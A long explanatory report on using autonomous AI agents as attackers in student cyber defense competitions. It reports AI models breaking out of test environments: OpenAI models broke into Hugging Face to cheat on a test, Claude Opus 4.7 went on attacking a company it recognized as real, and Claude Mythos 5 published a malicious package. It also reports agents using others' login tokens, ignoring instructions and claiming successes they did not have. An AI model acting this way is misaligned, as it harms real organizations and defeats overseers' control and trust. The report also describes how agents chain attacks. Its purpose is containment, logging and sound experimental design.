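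The developers first tried two existing AI agents, Cochise and OpenHands, on the exercise's office network of 46 machines. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had three attempts lasting 2 to 5.5 hours. Both agents surveyed the network well, but neither moved from one machine to another. The developers blamed poor judgment for this. Cochise rejected an attack that an experienced tester would have tried, because a version number looked wrong. OpenHands lost its connection to a machine eight times, and each time it broke in again without first making the connection more stable.

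AEGIS avoids some of these mistakes by starting with full access to the network it will attack, an advantage no intruder has. It works in four stages.

1. It scans every machine from the inside, lists the software, and tests which machines can reach which.
2. It searches public sources for known flaws in that software and for working code that exploits them. It also suggests configuration mistakes to exploit and tricks to play on users.
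3. It tries each attack separately, from a machine close enough to the target that firewalls don't affect the result. Language models are unreliable judges of their own success, so the agent has to leave a file on the target, and a separate check looks for it.
4. It links the attacks that worked into a path and carries that path out.

For the last stage, AEGIS uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a branching set of choices and spends more effort on the promising branches. The method normally relies on huge numbers of quick simulations. AEGIS runs real attacks that take 10 to 20 minutes each, so it needs good guesses about which to try first. It estimates the value of an attack as

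Q = p × 0.9 × V

where p is its confidence that the attack will work, from 0 to 1, and V is the value of the best position the attack could lead to. The 0.9 makes long chains slightly less attractive. If reaching the target counts as 1, a single attack with a confidence of 0.5 has a value of 0.45. Two attacks in a row, each with a confidence of 0.8, have a value of 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52, so AEGIS would lean toward the longer but more reliable route. When an attack fails, its value from that position drops to zero and the search backs up to another branch.

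One path AEGIS found went through several machines to the server that controls the whole Windows network. Preparing a scenario this way took days instead of months.

People still did much of the work. They set the target and decided what the attacker should do once it got there. They often stopped the search themselves when a path looked good enough, and selected three paths for the exercise. They also had to play the victim who opens a malicious attachment and give AEGIS some guidance on hiding its files from security software.

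AEGIS also doesn't generate persistence. The human-written scenarios each had two to four ways of keeping access, and they compromised 11 and 28 machines, while the AEGIS scenarios compromised three and four. The developers expect experts to add persistence and to keep each attack consistent with one kind of intruder. The lack of persistence would be a serious gap in CCDC, where the red team gets in within minutes and spends the rest of the weekend trying to stay in.

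The third stage could help CCDC even if volunteers do all the attacking. Of the 22 weaknesses that CyberForce's organizers planted in 2019, three never worked. A tool that tries every attack before the competition would probably have caught them.

### Did the players notice a difference?

Six blue teams took part in the CIDeX test. Over three days, each team faced the same two human-written scenarios and one of two AEGIS scenarios, each of which was used with three teams. The day after the exercise, participants answered 12 questions about each scenario on a seven-point scale, without knowing which scenario was AI-generated. Of the 129 participants, 84 responded, and 75 responses were usable.

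| Average rating out of 7 | Human-written | AEGIS | 90% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived learning | 5.51 | 5.48 | −0.27 to 0.22 |
| Engagement | 5.40 | 5.44 | −0.19 to 0.27 |
| Believability | 5.69 | 5.66 | −0.26 to 0.20 |
| Challenge | 5.51 | 5.50 | −0.24 to 0.21 |

A small study can easily miss a real difference, so the researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference of a chosen size. They chose half a standard deviation, or about half a point on the scale. The study had a better than 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, and the test ruled one out on all four measures. A difference of a fifth of a point could still exist, but it would hardly matter when choosing between the two kinds of scenario.

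So the test was sensitive enough to detect a sizable difference in ratings. It is less clear how informative the ratings are. Around 80% of the variation came from differences between people, which suggests that participants who liked the exercise liked all of it. The four measures were also so closely correlated that they amount to little more than one overall opinion. Many answers were at the top of the scale, which tends to hide differences. Of the 129 participants, 54 gave no usable response, and nobody tested what the participants had learned.

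The human-written scenarios used many more techniques, but participants apparently didn't feel they learned more from them. The developers suggest that simpler attacks may be enough for training. That could be right, but the extra techniques may also have taught people things that a questionnaire doesn't measure, such as how to find an implant that comes back. Settling this would require testing participants' skills.

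In a large national exercise, participants who found a scenario more challenging were also more engaged, with no sign of a point where more challenge reduced engagement. This complicates the idea that an attack can be too hard, but it is only a correlation, and students at their first qualifier might react differently.

The test also used attacks chosen in advance. AEGIS replaced the scenario writer, but the results don't show how an agent would respond when the blue team removes it from the network.

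### How much planning an agent needs

In *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), Mamun, Gaber and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada and the University of Windsor tested five language models as attacking agents on an isolated Windows network. Each agent started with access to one machine and had to reach a protected file on another.

The agents got three levels of help. In one version, an expert gave the agent an ordered list of tasks and a way to check each one. In another, the agent wrote its own list. In the fully autonomous version, it had only the objective and whatever it could learn from the first machine. A second copy of the same model judged which tasks the agent had completed. The expert's list had nine tasks in the simpler scenario and ten in the harder one, which required more moves between machines.

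| Who planned the attack | Best run, simpler scenario | Best run, harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | 9 of 9 tasks (three models) | 6 of 10 (two models) |
| The agent | 19 of 20 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8 of 20 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| The agent, with only the objective | 16 of 20 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 10 of 20 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because agents that wrote their own task lists were scored on those lists. In the autonomous run that completed 16 of 20 tasks, the agent never reached the file. In the run that completed 19 of 20, the agent failed to get the administrator's password but found another route to the file, as a good operator would.

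An expert's plan also saved time. With the plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the simpler scenario in 17 minutes. Its best autonomous run took 199 minutes, didn't reach the file, and used nearly ten times as many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge.

These were the best of several runs, so typical results were worse. A student team at a competition faces whatever run it gets. The agents often repeated a failed action with trivial changes, and one spent 15 attempts on a single password. Others failed to get a password and then carried on as if they had it. Mamun and colleagues compared the agents to junior operators who need explicit instructions, and recommended using them under close expert supervision.

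An experienced colleague would probably notice an operator trying the same thing for the fifteenth time and suggest something else. An unattended agent has no such colleague, although a program that detects repetition could help. The study used models from late 2025, and newer ones need much less help.

### Twelve runs out of twelve

The clearest sign of this is the December 2026 test in which two OpenAI models beat Zero Energy, the hardest network of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network's builders had worked out the likely threats to it and had its security design reviewed, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

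GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Thesis9 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

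This consistency matters to a competition as much as skill. In April, the AI Security Institute found that the best model at the time finished an easier network in three of ten attempts. If organizers had sent that model against ten student teams with similar results, three teams would have faced a complete attack and the other seven a partial one, by chance.

Twelve successes in a row are far better, though they don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. At that rate, it would get into all ten networks of a competition only about 8% of the time. The true success rate against a CCDC network is probably much higher, since the organizers leave many vulnerabilities in it.

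AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so competition organizers using an ordinary account might run into refusals like those the volunteers met in 2026. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, which makes the result a weaker measure of their ability to break in from outside. That matters less for CCDC, where red teams get a foothold within minutes anyway.

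The lack of defenders matters more, because a password that the agent found in the first hour of a Zero Energy run would still work in the fifth. At a competition, students might change the password, restart the machine, block the agent's address or restore a snapshot. The agent would then have to notice that it had lost access, work out why, and return by another route without exposing its remaining implants.

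Newer models are getting better at recovering from setbacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a set of complete attacks that require a model to plan, adapt and recover when a step fails. The average success rate on these attacks rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. However, recovering from a failed step is easier than dealing with eight students who have just found the intruder and are looking for the rest of its implants.

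The Astra models could therefore probably carry out the opening of a CCDC attack and much of the spreading that follows without help. It is still unknown whether they could stay in a network for two days against a live blue team.

### The rest of the job

Breaking in is only part of what the volunteers do, and the other duties suit different kinds of software.

Scripts do best at treating teams equally. Agents would remove one source of unfairness, since no student team would face a famous operator while its rival faced a newcomer, but they would add another, since their runs would differ by chance. A sensible compromise would be to start with the same script against every team, check that it worked on every network, and then give each agent the same model, time and budget. If one agent loses an hour to refusals or a broken connection, organizers could pause the others.

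Restraint on the first day is also easy for a script, which does nothing until its scheduled time. An agent has to collect passwords and copy files all day without breaking anything or drawing attention. Qweary found in 2026 that agents don't always follow standing instructions. The retry loops in the Canadian study would also be noisy, and Mamun and colleagues noted that their agents left the kind of traces that standard monitoring tools look for, though they didn't measure how often defenders would notice.

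Organizers could enforce the quiet day themselves by withholding destructive tools until the second morning. This isn't enough if the agent can run any command, because anyone with administrator access can delete a database without special tools. The agent would have to act through a program that checks each command and blocks the destructive ones.

Easing off a struggling team takes more judgment, but software could follow a simple rule, such as pausing disruptive attacks on any team that has had more than half its services down for an hour. Organizers could publish the rule in advance and apply it to every team. This would be more open than a red team lead's private decision, though it would still narrow the gap between strong and weak teams.

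Such a rule can't distinguish a team that is patiently rebuilding from one that has given up, though a person who can see the students often can. An agent might get some idea from the students' network activity, and it could be told to come back by the same route to give them another chance to find it. None of these studies tested whether an agent can do this well, so a human is the safer choice for now.

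Ending the agent's program doesn't end the attack, because its implants still restart by themselves and any attacks it has scheduled still run. Stopping the attack on command also requires shutting down the command-and-control servers and canceling whatever the agent has scheduled. Organizers should rehearse this before the event, on a network where the agent has already spent a few hours.

Agents can explain an attack afterwards better than a tired volunteer can, because software can record every command with its time and result. But an agent's own summary can be wrong, as the Canadian agents showed when they carried on with passwords they didn't have. A debrief for students should therefore be based on the log and on independent checks, like the file that AEGIS looks for. Students could then ask an agent about the record for as long as they liked, instead of relying on a short conversation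 with an operator.

### Keeping the attacker inside the competition

Human volunteers also know which systems are part of the competition. In 2026, an AI model broke into a real company because it had the same name as a fictional one, which nobody on a volunteer red team would do.

The first case to become public involved a different company. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The two models did this to cheat on the test, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026). The models also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's technical report on the incident.

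Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that these models hadn't needed to escape the test environment. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the environment, had left the connection open.

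In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company whose web address matched the target's name. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, it eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned that publishing it would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. In the last run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped once it realized the company was real.

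A similar problem at AISI became public in early August. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools and told them which networks they could attack. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless used someone else's login token and registered accounts with outside services while looking for a way into the simulated network. Another lab's models caused most of the 19 incidents. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) identifies Claude Mythos 5 as one of the models that took unauthorized actions.

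A competition that runs an unattended attacker needs to plan for all of this before it worries about how good the attacker is.

**Network isolation.** Anthropic and Irregular both believed the connection was closed. Organizers should therefore try to reach outside networks from the agent's own machine, by every route they can think of, before the event and after any change to the network. A model that runs on its maker's computers needs one outside connection, which should pass through a gateway that carries no other traffic. An open-weight model, like the one AEGIS uses, can run on site without an outside connection.

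A firewall should enforce the list of addresses the automated attacker may target, because an instruction alone didn't restrain the agents at AISI. Clear instructions still matter. Anthropic thought its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. For CCDC, the list should leave out the organizers' scoring machines and should also cover outside accounts and services. Someone should check that no real company uses the fictional company's name or web address.

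Ten student networks have at most about 100 servers in total, so an automated attacker that contacts 9,000 addresses has clearly gone wrong. A rate limit on new addresses would stop it early. A rate limit on requests would also protect the students, whose disks can fill up with recordings of the attacker's failed attempts.

Any attempt by an automated attacker to reach a forbidden address should pause it automatically and alert a person on duty who has the authority to end the run. The research model stopped by itself, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. These results are encouraging, but Opus 4.7 went on attacking a company it knew to be real, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of noticing it, but it noticed on July 28, three days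 after the test began, by which time a CCDC event would have been over.

**Complete logs.** Part of a red team agent's job is to erase its tracks, so its logs have to go straight to a machine it can't reach. They should include its reasoning as well as its commands. Anthropic could work out what had happened, and whom to warn, because it had kept the transcripts. The two organizations it managed to contact hadn't noticed that anyone had broken in.

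## Designing a fair comparison of human and AI attackers

With complete logs, organizers can also use a competition as an experiment to measure how well an AI attacks or how well teams defend against one. But the results mean little if the entrants faced different conditions, as they did in Anthropic's first two CCDC entries.

In February 2025, Claude defended a network in the Western Regional's qualifier and placed 10th of 28. In March, it placed sixth of nine at the regional. Judged by rank alone, Claude got worse, since it beat two-thirds of its rivals at the first event and three of eight at the second.

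Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) gives reasons to distrust that reading. At the qualifier, the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the human teams. But Anthropic's researchers had accidentally given Claude an outdated tool for running commands, and Claude eventually stopped working and wrote philosophical notes on how a server nobody can reach is perfectly secure.

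By the regional, the AI had better tools, and it kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the students' services. It also didn't have to defend physical devices such as security cameras, because nobody could reproduce the students' setup for it. The regional lasted 16 hours instead of eight, and every rival had qualified for it.

Some of these differences helped Claude and others hurt it, and a rank can't be adjusted for them afterwards, so the lower finish may even have been the better performance.

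### One defender, two attackers

A score can mislead in the same way, even in a simulation that researchers fully control. CAGE Challenge 4 simulates a company network so that researchers can compare software defenders that learned by trial and reward. The simulator deducts points when users lose work, can't reach a service, or suffer a completed attack, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better.

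In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran the benchmark's two standard defenders against its usual attacker and against Wrecker, an attacker they wrote.

| Defender | Usual attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −842.76 |
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1,115.65 |

Wrecker chooses among the same actions as the usual attacker, but takes full control of machines sooner, does damage more often and keeps returning to machines it already holds. These differences alone made both defenders lose about six times as many points.

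H-MARL Expert did better than KEEP against both attackers. But listing H-MARL's score against Wrecker beside KEEP's score against the usual attacker would make H-MARL look more than four times worse. A defender's score therefore measures its performance only against the attacker it faced. The same is true of a student team's score against a particular red team cell or AI agent.

The audit found two other problems that a competition could easily share. Against the usual attacker, 40.3 of the 50.9 points separating the defenders came from a one-point penalty for restoring a machine, which the benchmark's published reward tables don't list. CCDC events also penalize teams for restoring servers, so organizers should report those penalties separately. Chance also had a considerable effect, with two identical copies of KEEP differing by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 simulated episodes.

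Rice and colleagues checked five published tables that compared defenders or attackers on this benchmark. None contained all the information needed to compare the numbers, such as which attacker the defenders had faced.

### What to hold equal

**Starting access.** Both attackers should begin with the same account on the same kind of machine, or both with no access. *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* (Holm and Helgeson, 2026) tested four automated attackers from four starting points: an administrator and an ordinary user, each on Windows and on Linux. Before every run, the researchers restored all the machines from snapshots and checked them, then let the program run unattended for six hours. One program, Caldera, set off significantly more alerts when it started with administrator access, so starting access alone can make an attacker look careless.

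Giving both sides equal hours is a different test from giving them equal money. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The cheaper version of the study's own agent, ARTEMIS, cost $291 for 16 hours. At the paper's rate of $60 an hour for a professional, three operators would cost $2,880 for the same 16 hours, enough to run nearly ten such agents. CCDC's volunteers are unpaid, but their hours are scarce. The simplest choice is to give both sides the same number of hours and report operator-hours and computing costs beside the result.

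**Tools.** The program around a model can matter as much as the model. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's Codex, and none inside a third program. Organizers should therefore name the whole system they tested.

Forcing human and AI attackers to use identical tools would also be unfair. The AI agent ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. It also broke into an old server that the professionals abandoned because their browsers refused to load the page. It makes more sense to let each side use its normal tools, with the same limits on which systems it may reach.

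Human and AI attackers should start with the same prior knowledge. The AI agent ARTEMIS placed second overall, but the one professional who beat it had done significant scouting before the official start, so the result doesn't show who would have won from an even start. In CCDC, veteran volunteers know the organizers' habits, and an agent's instructions may draw on recordings of past events. Both sides should get the same briefing about a newly built network, and the agent's developers should freeze its instructions before they see that briefing.

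Human and AI attackers need the same rules of engagement, including the same list of permitted targets and the same limits on destruction. If an agent refuses an authorized attack, the refusal should count as part of its performance, and an operator shouldn't quietly carry out the attack for it.

According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, Anthropic's staff gave Claude only minimal help in its 2025 contests, usually when it needed to install software. "Minimal" is hard to compare between events, so a log should record the time and content of every human message to the agent. A person who watches the agent and can stop it isn't helping it, as long as they never suggest what to try next.

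The log should also record which commands actually ran. CAGE 4's simulator silently discards a command sent to a defender that is still busy with its previous command. In one of Rice and colleagues' tests, only 35.8% of a supervising program's commands took effect, so counting the commands it sent would have badly overestimated how much it did.

A red team lead who eases off a struggling student team to help it learn makes the human attackers look weaker than they are. During the measured hours, the lead should either make no such adjustments or make them on both networks by the same rule and record them.

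### What to measure

No single outcome covers everything an intruder does.

| Outcome | How to define it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first control | From the start until a check confirms administrator access | Everything that happens after entry |
| Access surviving eviction | Whether the attacker holds control an hour after students try to remove it | Intruders the students never notice and so never try to remove |
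| Time to detection | From the attacker's first logged action to the first correct student report | Students who notice an intruder but report it late |
| Service loss | Failed service checks, with the cause of each outage where known | Spying, theft and access saved for later |
| Data taken | Planted files that reach the attacker's server | Files the attacker reads without copying |

Time to first control will be a nearly useless measure at most CCDC events, because default passwords let any competent attacker in within minutes. Access that survives eviction attempts is closer to what makes these competitions unusual, but it can be measured only if the students try to evict the attacker, so an attacker who goes unnoticed all day would have no result despite having done extremely well.

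*Synthetic APTs* (2026), which pits AI attackers against AI defenders, measures time to detection from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first alert, log entry or response. With student defenders, an alert that nobody reads shouldn't count as detection. If the students never find an intruder, the recorded time is only a minimum.

The organizers should check for themselves whether an attacker controls a system, for instance by using the markers that operators already plant, because attackers can be wrong about their own success. In Lin and colleagues' study, eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, while 82% and 55% of the findings from the two versions of ARTEMIS, an AI agent, were valid. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the website had sent it back to the login page.

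### What earlier trials compared

In *Evaluation of a Red Team Automation Tool in Live Cyber Defence Exercises* (Holm and Reuben, 2024), 72 security analysts defended against both human red teams and Lore, an automated attacker from Sweden's defense research agency. The researchers tested ten hypotheses about differences in how the analysts perceived and handled the two kinds of attack, and found no significant difference for any of them.

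They concluded that the analysts couldn't tell Lore from the human red team. That conclusion is slightly too strong without an equivalence test like the one in *AEGIS*, though that test covered only attacks chosen in advance.

| Trial | Attackers | Defenders | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm and Reuben | Lore and human red teams | 72 analysts in two exercises | Analysts' opinions and incident reports |
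| *AEGIS* | AI-written and human-written scenarios | Six blue teams | Ratings by participants who didn't know which was which |
| Lin and colleagues | AI agents and ten professionals | University staff who knew of the test | Number, difficulty and severity of valid findings |

Lin and colleagues used the most realistic network, but its defenders weren't trying to win. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The sample was also too small for meaningful statistical tests.

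*Use of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents in Cyber Ranges* describes another exercise in which automated attackers left evidence for human blue teams, and the researchers looked for that evidence in the teams' forensic reports. This is a good way to check whether defenders found the evidence, but the study demonstrated the agents and did not compare them directly with human attackers.

The best precedent for random assignment is a test of an AI defender at a 2022 NATO exercise. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* reports that organizers gave a prototype to three of six teams, chosen at random, and compared uptime and the teams' own reports. The test's weakness is its small number of teams. There are only 20 ways to choose three teams from six, so even if all three assisted teams had beaten all three others, a two-sided test based only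 on the teams' ranking would have given p = 0.10.

Trials without people can have much tighter controls. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) runs each scenario first without a defending agent and then with one, which isolates the effect of having a defender. A competition could similarly run the AI attacker on an undefended copy of the network before the event.

None of these trials randomly assigned a human cell and an adapting AI agent to matching networks while the same people tried to remove both. CCDC could run such a trial because its organizers already build identical networks and recruit human attackers.

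### Ten teams and twenty networks

Suppose ten blue teams each defend two copies of a small network. A separate coin toss for each team decides which copy a human cell attacks and which an AI agent attacks.

The coin toss matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. Pogorelec reported that 17 of the top 25 teams at a 2026 Hack The Box contest used AI agents, and that the teams that brought them were mostly strong ones. Comparing those teams with the rest would credit AI with skill the teams already had.

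Giving each team both attackers also removes most of the effect of the team's own ability on the comparison, since a weak team is weak on both networks. And because every team faces the AI, no team's place in the standings depends on which attacker it was assigned.

Before the event, the organizers choose one main outcome, such as how long each attacker holds verified administrator control. For each team, they record which attacker held control longer. If the two attackers are equally good, either one is equally likely to hold control longer against any given team, so the results for ten teams are like ten tosses of a fair coin.

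Ten tosses have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely results. In ten of them, exactly nine teams favor the AI, and in one, all ten do. The human cells could win by the same margins, so the total doubles:

p = 2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.02

This is a two-sided sign test, and 0.02 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. There are 45 ways for exactly eight teams to favor the AI, so a result of eight to two gives

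p = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.11

The same attacker must therefore do better against at least nine of the ten teams. If neither attacker ever gains control of one team's networks, that team counts as a tie and is excluded, and the same attacker must do better against eight of the remaining nine. With two ties, the same attacker must do better against all eight remaining teams.

The sign test is simple and hard to skew, but it ignores the size of each difference. An attacker who holds control for five extra minutes counts as much as one who holds it for five extra hours. Rice and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a supervising program to KEEP. Its average score rose by 12.5 points, with the lower end of the 95% interval just above zero, but it did better in only 57 of 100 episodes, and the sign test gave p = 0.129. A few large gains had raised the average. Organizers should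 publish every team's difference so that readers can see both its direction and its size.

They should also avoid testing all five outcomes and reporting only whichever is significant. If the outcomes were independent and the attackers equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 10%.

Each agent's result also depends partly on luck. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different strategies in 100 runs against an unchanging target. Running an agent once against each of ten teams gives some idea of how it usually performs, but one run can't establish how a particular team would fare against it again.

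### How the networks interfere with each other

The arithmetic assumes that each attacker's result depends only on that attacker and the defenders, but when one group of students defends both networks, the result also depends on the other attacker.

If the agent sets off alarms all morning while the human cell works quietly, most of the students will move to the agent's network, which helps the human cell keep its access for longer. Organizers could randomly assign four students to each network and keep them there during the measured hours. One group may be stronger than the other, which adds random error to the result, but random assignment keeps that difference from consistently favoring one attacker.

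Students can also apply what they learn on one network to the other. If they find an implant on one, they will look for it on the other, and if both attackers use the same public tool, catching one may expose the other. This will often make the two results more alike and hide a real difference. Putting the students defending each network in separate rooms would help. Using different passwords and flaws on each network would also help, but the networks would then match less closely.

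Another option is to run the attacks one after the other in random order, with all eight students defending one network at a time. This avoids dividing their attention. But the students would be more experienced and more tired when they faced the second attack, so the order might affect the results more than the attacker does.

Attackers assigned to different teams should also share nothing during the measured hours, whether they are human cells or AI agents. Red team cells normally share discoveries, and agents can share files. If one cell finds a hole and tells the other nine, one lucky discovery could decide all ten comparisons, and the test would wrongly treat them as independent.

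### Why one regional isn't enough

An experiment with ten teams can detect only a large difference. Suppose the AI would outlast the human cell against 80% of teams. The chance that it does so against at least nine of the ten is only 38%, so most such experiments would find no significant difference. Organizers should report a nonsignificant result as inconclusive, because it wouldn't show that the attackers were equal.

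Three regionals with ten teams each would provide 30 pairs, and a difference in the same direction in 21 of them would give p = 0.04.

| Share of teams against which the AI is truly better | Chance of a significant result with 10 teams | With 30 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 59% |
| 80% | 38% | 94% |
| 90% | 74% | Over 99% |

The regionals can use different networks and scoring because each comparison stays within one team. They all need the same main outcome and the same AI system, but keeping the system unchanged could be difficult if its developer updates the model during the February-to-April season. A team that appears at both a regional and the national final should count once.

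Human attackers are harder to recruit. Thirty cells of two people need 60 operators, and some events can't find even one operator per team. A small pool of cells could attack at several regionals, but the result would then depend heavily on those few people. Even with 30 different cells, the experiment compares them with only one AI system, and another might do much better or worse.

### Measuring students who came to learn

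A good experimenter would leave a team alone even after it had been stuck for three hours, because that time is part of the result, whereas a good teacher would give it a hint.

The easiest compromise is to measure first and teach afterward. For example, the first six hours could be for measurement, with no hints and no changes in pressure. After that, the volunteers could teach as they liked, such as by repeating an attack the students had missed or explaining what both attackers had done. Teams that collapse early would suffer most, because they would get no relief during the measurement period. Pausing destructive attacks by the same rule on both networks would limit this harm. The log should record each pause, so that an attacker stopped by the rule isn't mistaken for a gentle one.

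Students should also agree to take part. Lin and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, and their professionals consented to screen recordings and received $2,000 each. *AEGIS* relied on a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire, which the exercise's leaders approved as routine feedback. Their approval seems adequate for a questionnaire, but an experiment that records students' work and changes who attacks them needs safeguards closer to those Lin and colleagues used.

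Consent is awkward in a contest because a student who refuses may fear letting down seven teammates or annoying a coach. Organizers should ask each student privately and promise that refusing won't affect the team's place. They can't easily remove one student's actions from a team's record, so if anyone refuses, the whole team should play the same event but be left out of the published data. If two teams were left out, eight would remain, and the results from all eight would have to go in the same direction. Organizers therefore need to settle consent before deciding how many regionals to include.

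### Should the defenders know which attacker is which?

Students should know that one of their attackers is an AI and that researchers are recording the event. But there is a good case for not telling them which network the AI is attacking. If they knew, they might plant messages to confuse a language model, or watch that network more closely out of curiosity. Withholding this is also realistic, since a company under attack usually doesn't know whether its attacker is a human or an AI.

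Hiding whether an attacker is human or AI may be difficult. *AttackMate* (2026), a paper on automating realistic attacks, warns that how an attack is carried out affects the traces it leaves, which defenders study. They might recognize a machine by hundreds of nearly identical requests in a minute, or a volunteer by a ransom note demanding squats. Organizers can ban jokes during the measured hours, but they shouldn't slow the agent to a human pace, since speed may be one of its main advantages.

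Defenders don't always find it obvious who is attacking, though. Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* that defenders at Standoff, a Russian cyber exercise where AI agents joined the human hackers in October 2026, spent eight hours trying to work out who was behind the attacks.

The people who grade the students' incident reports shouldn't know which attacker was involved, whether or not the students know. Before the debrief, organizers should also ask each team to guess which network the AI attacked and explain why. If nine of the ten teams guess correctly, the same sign test indicates that students could tell which attacker was the AI, and some of the difference between the attackers may come from how students treated an opponent they recognized.
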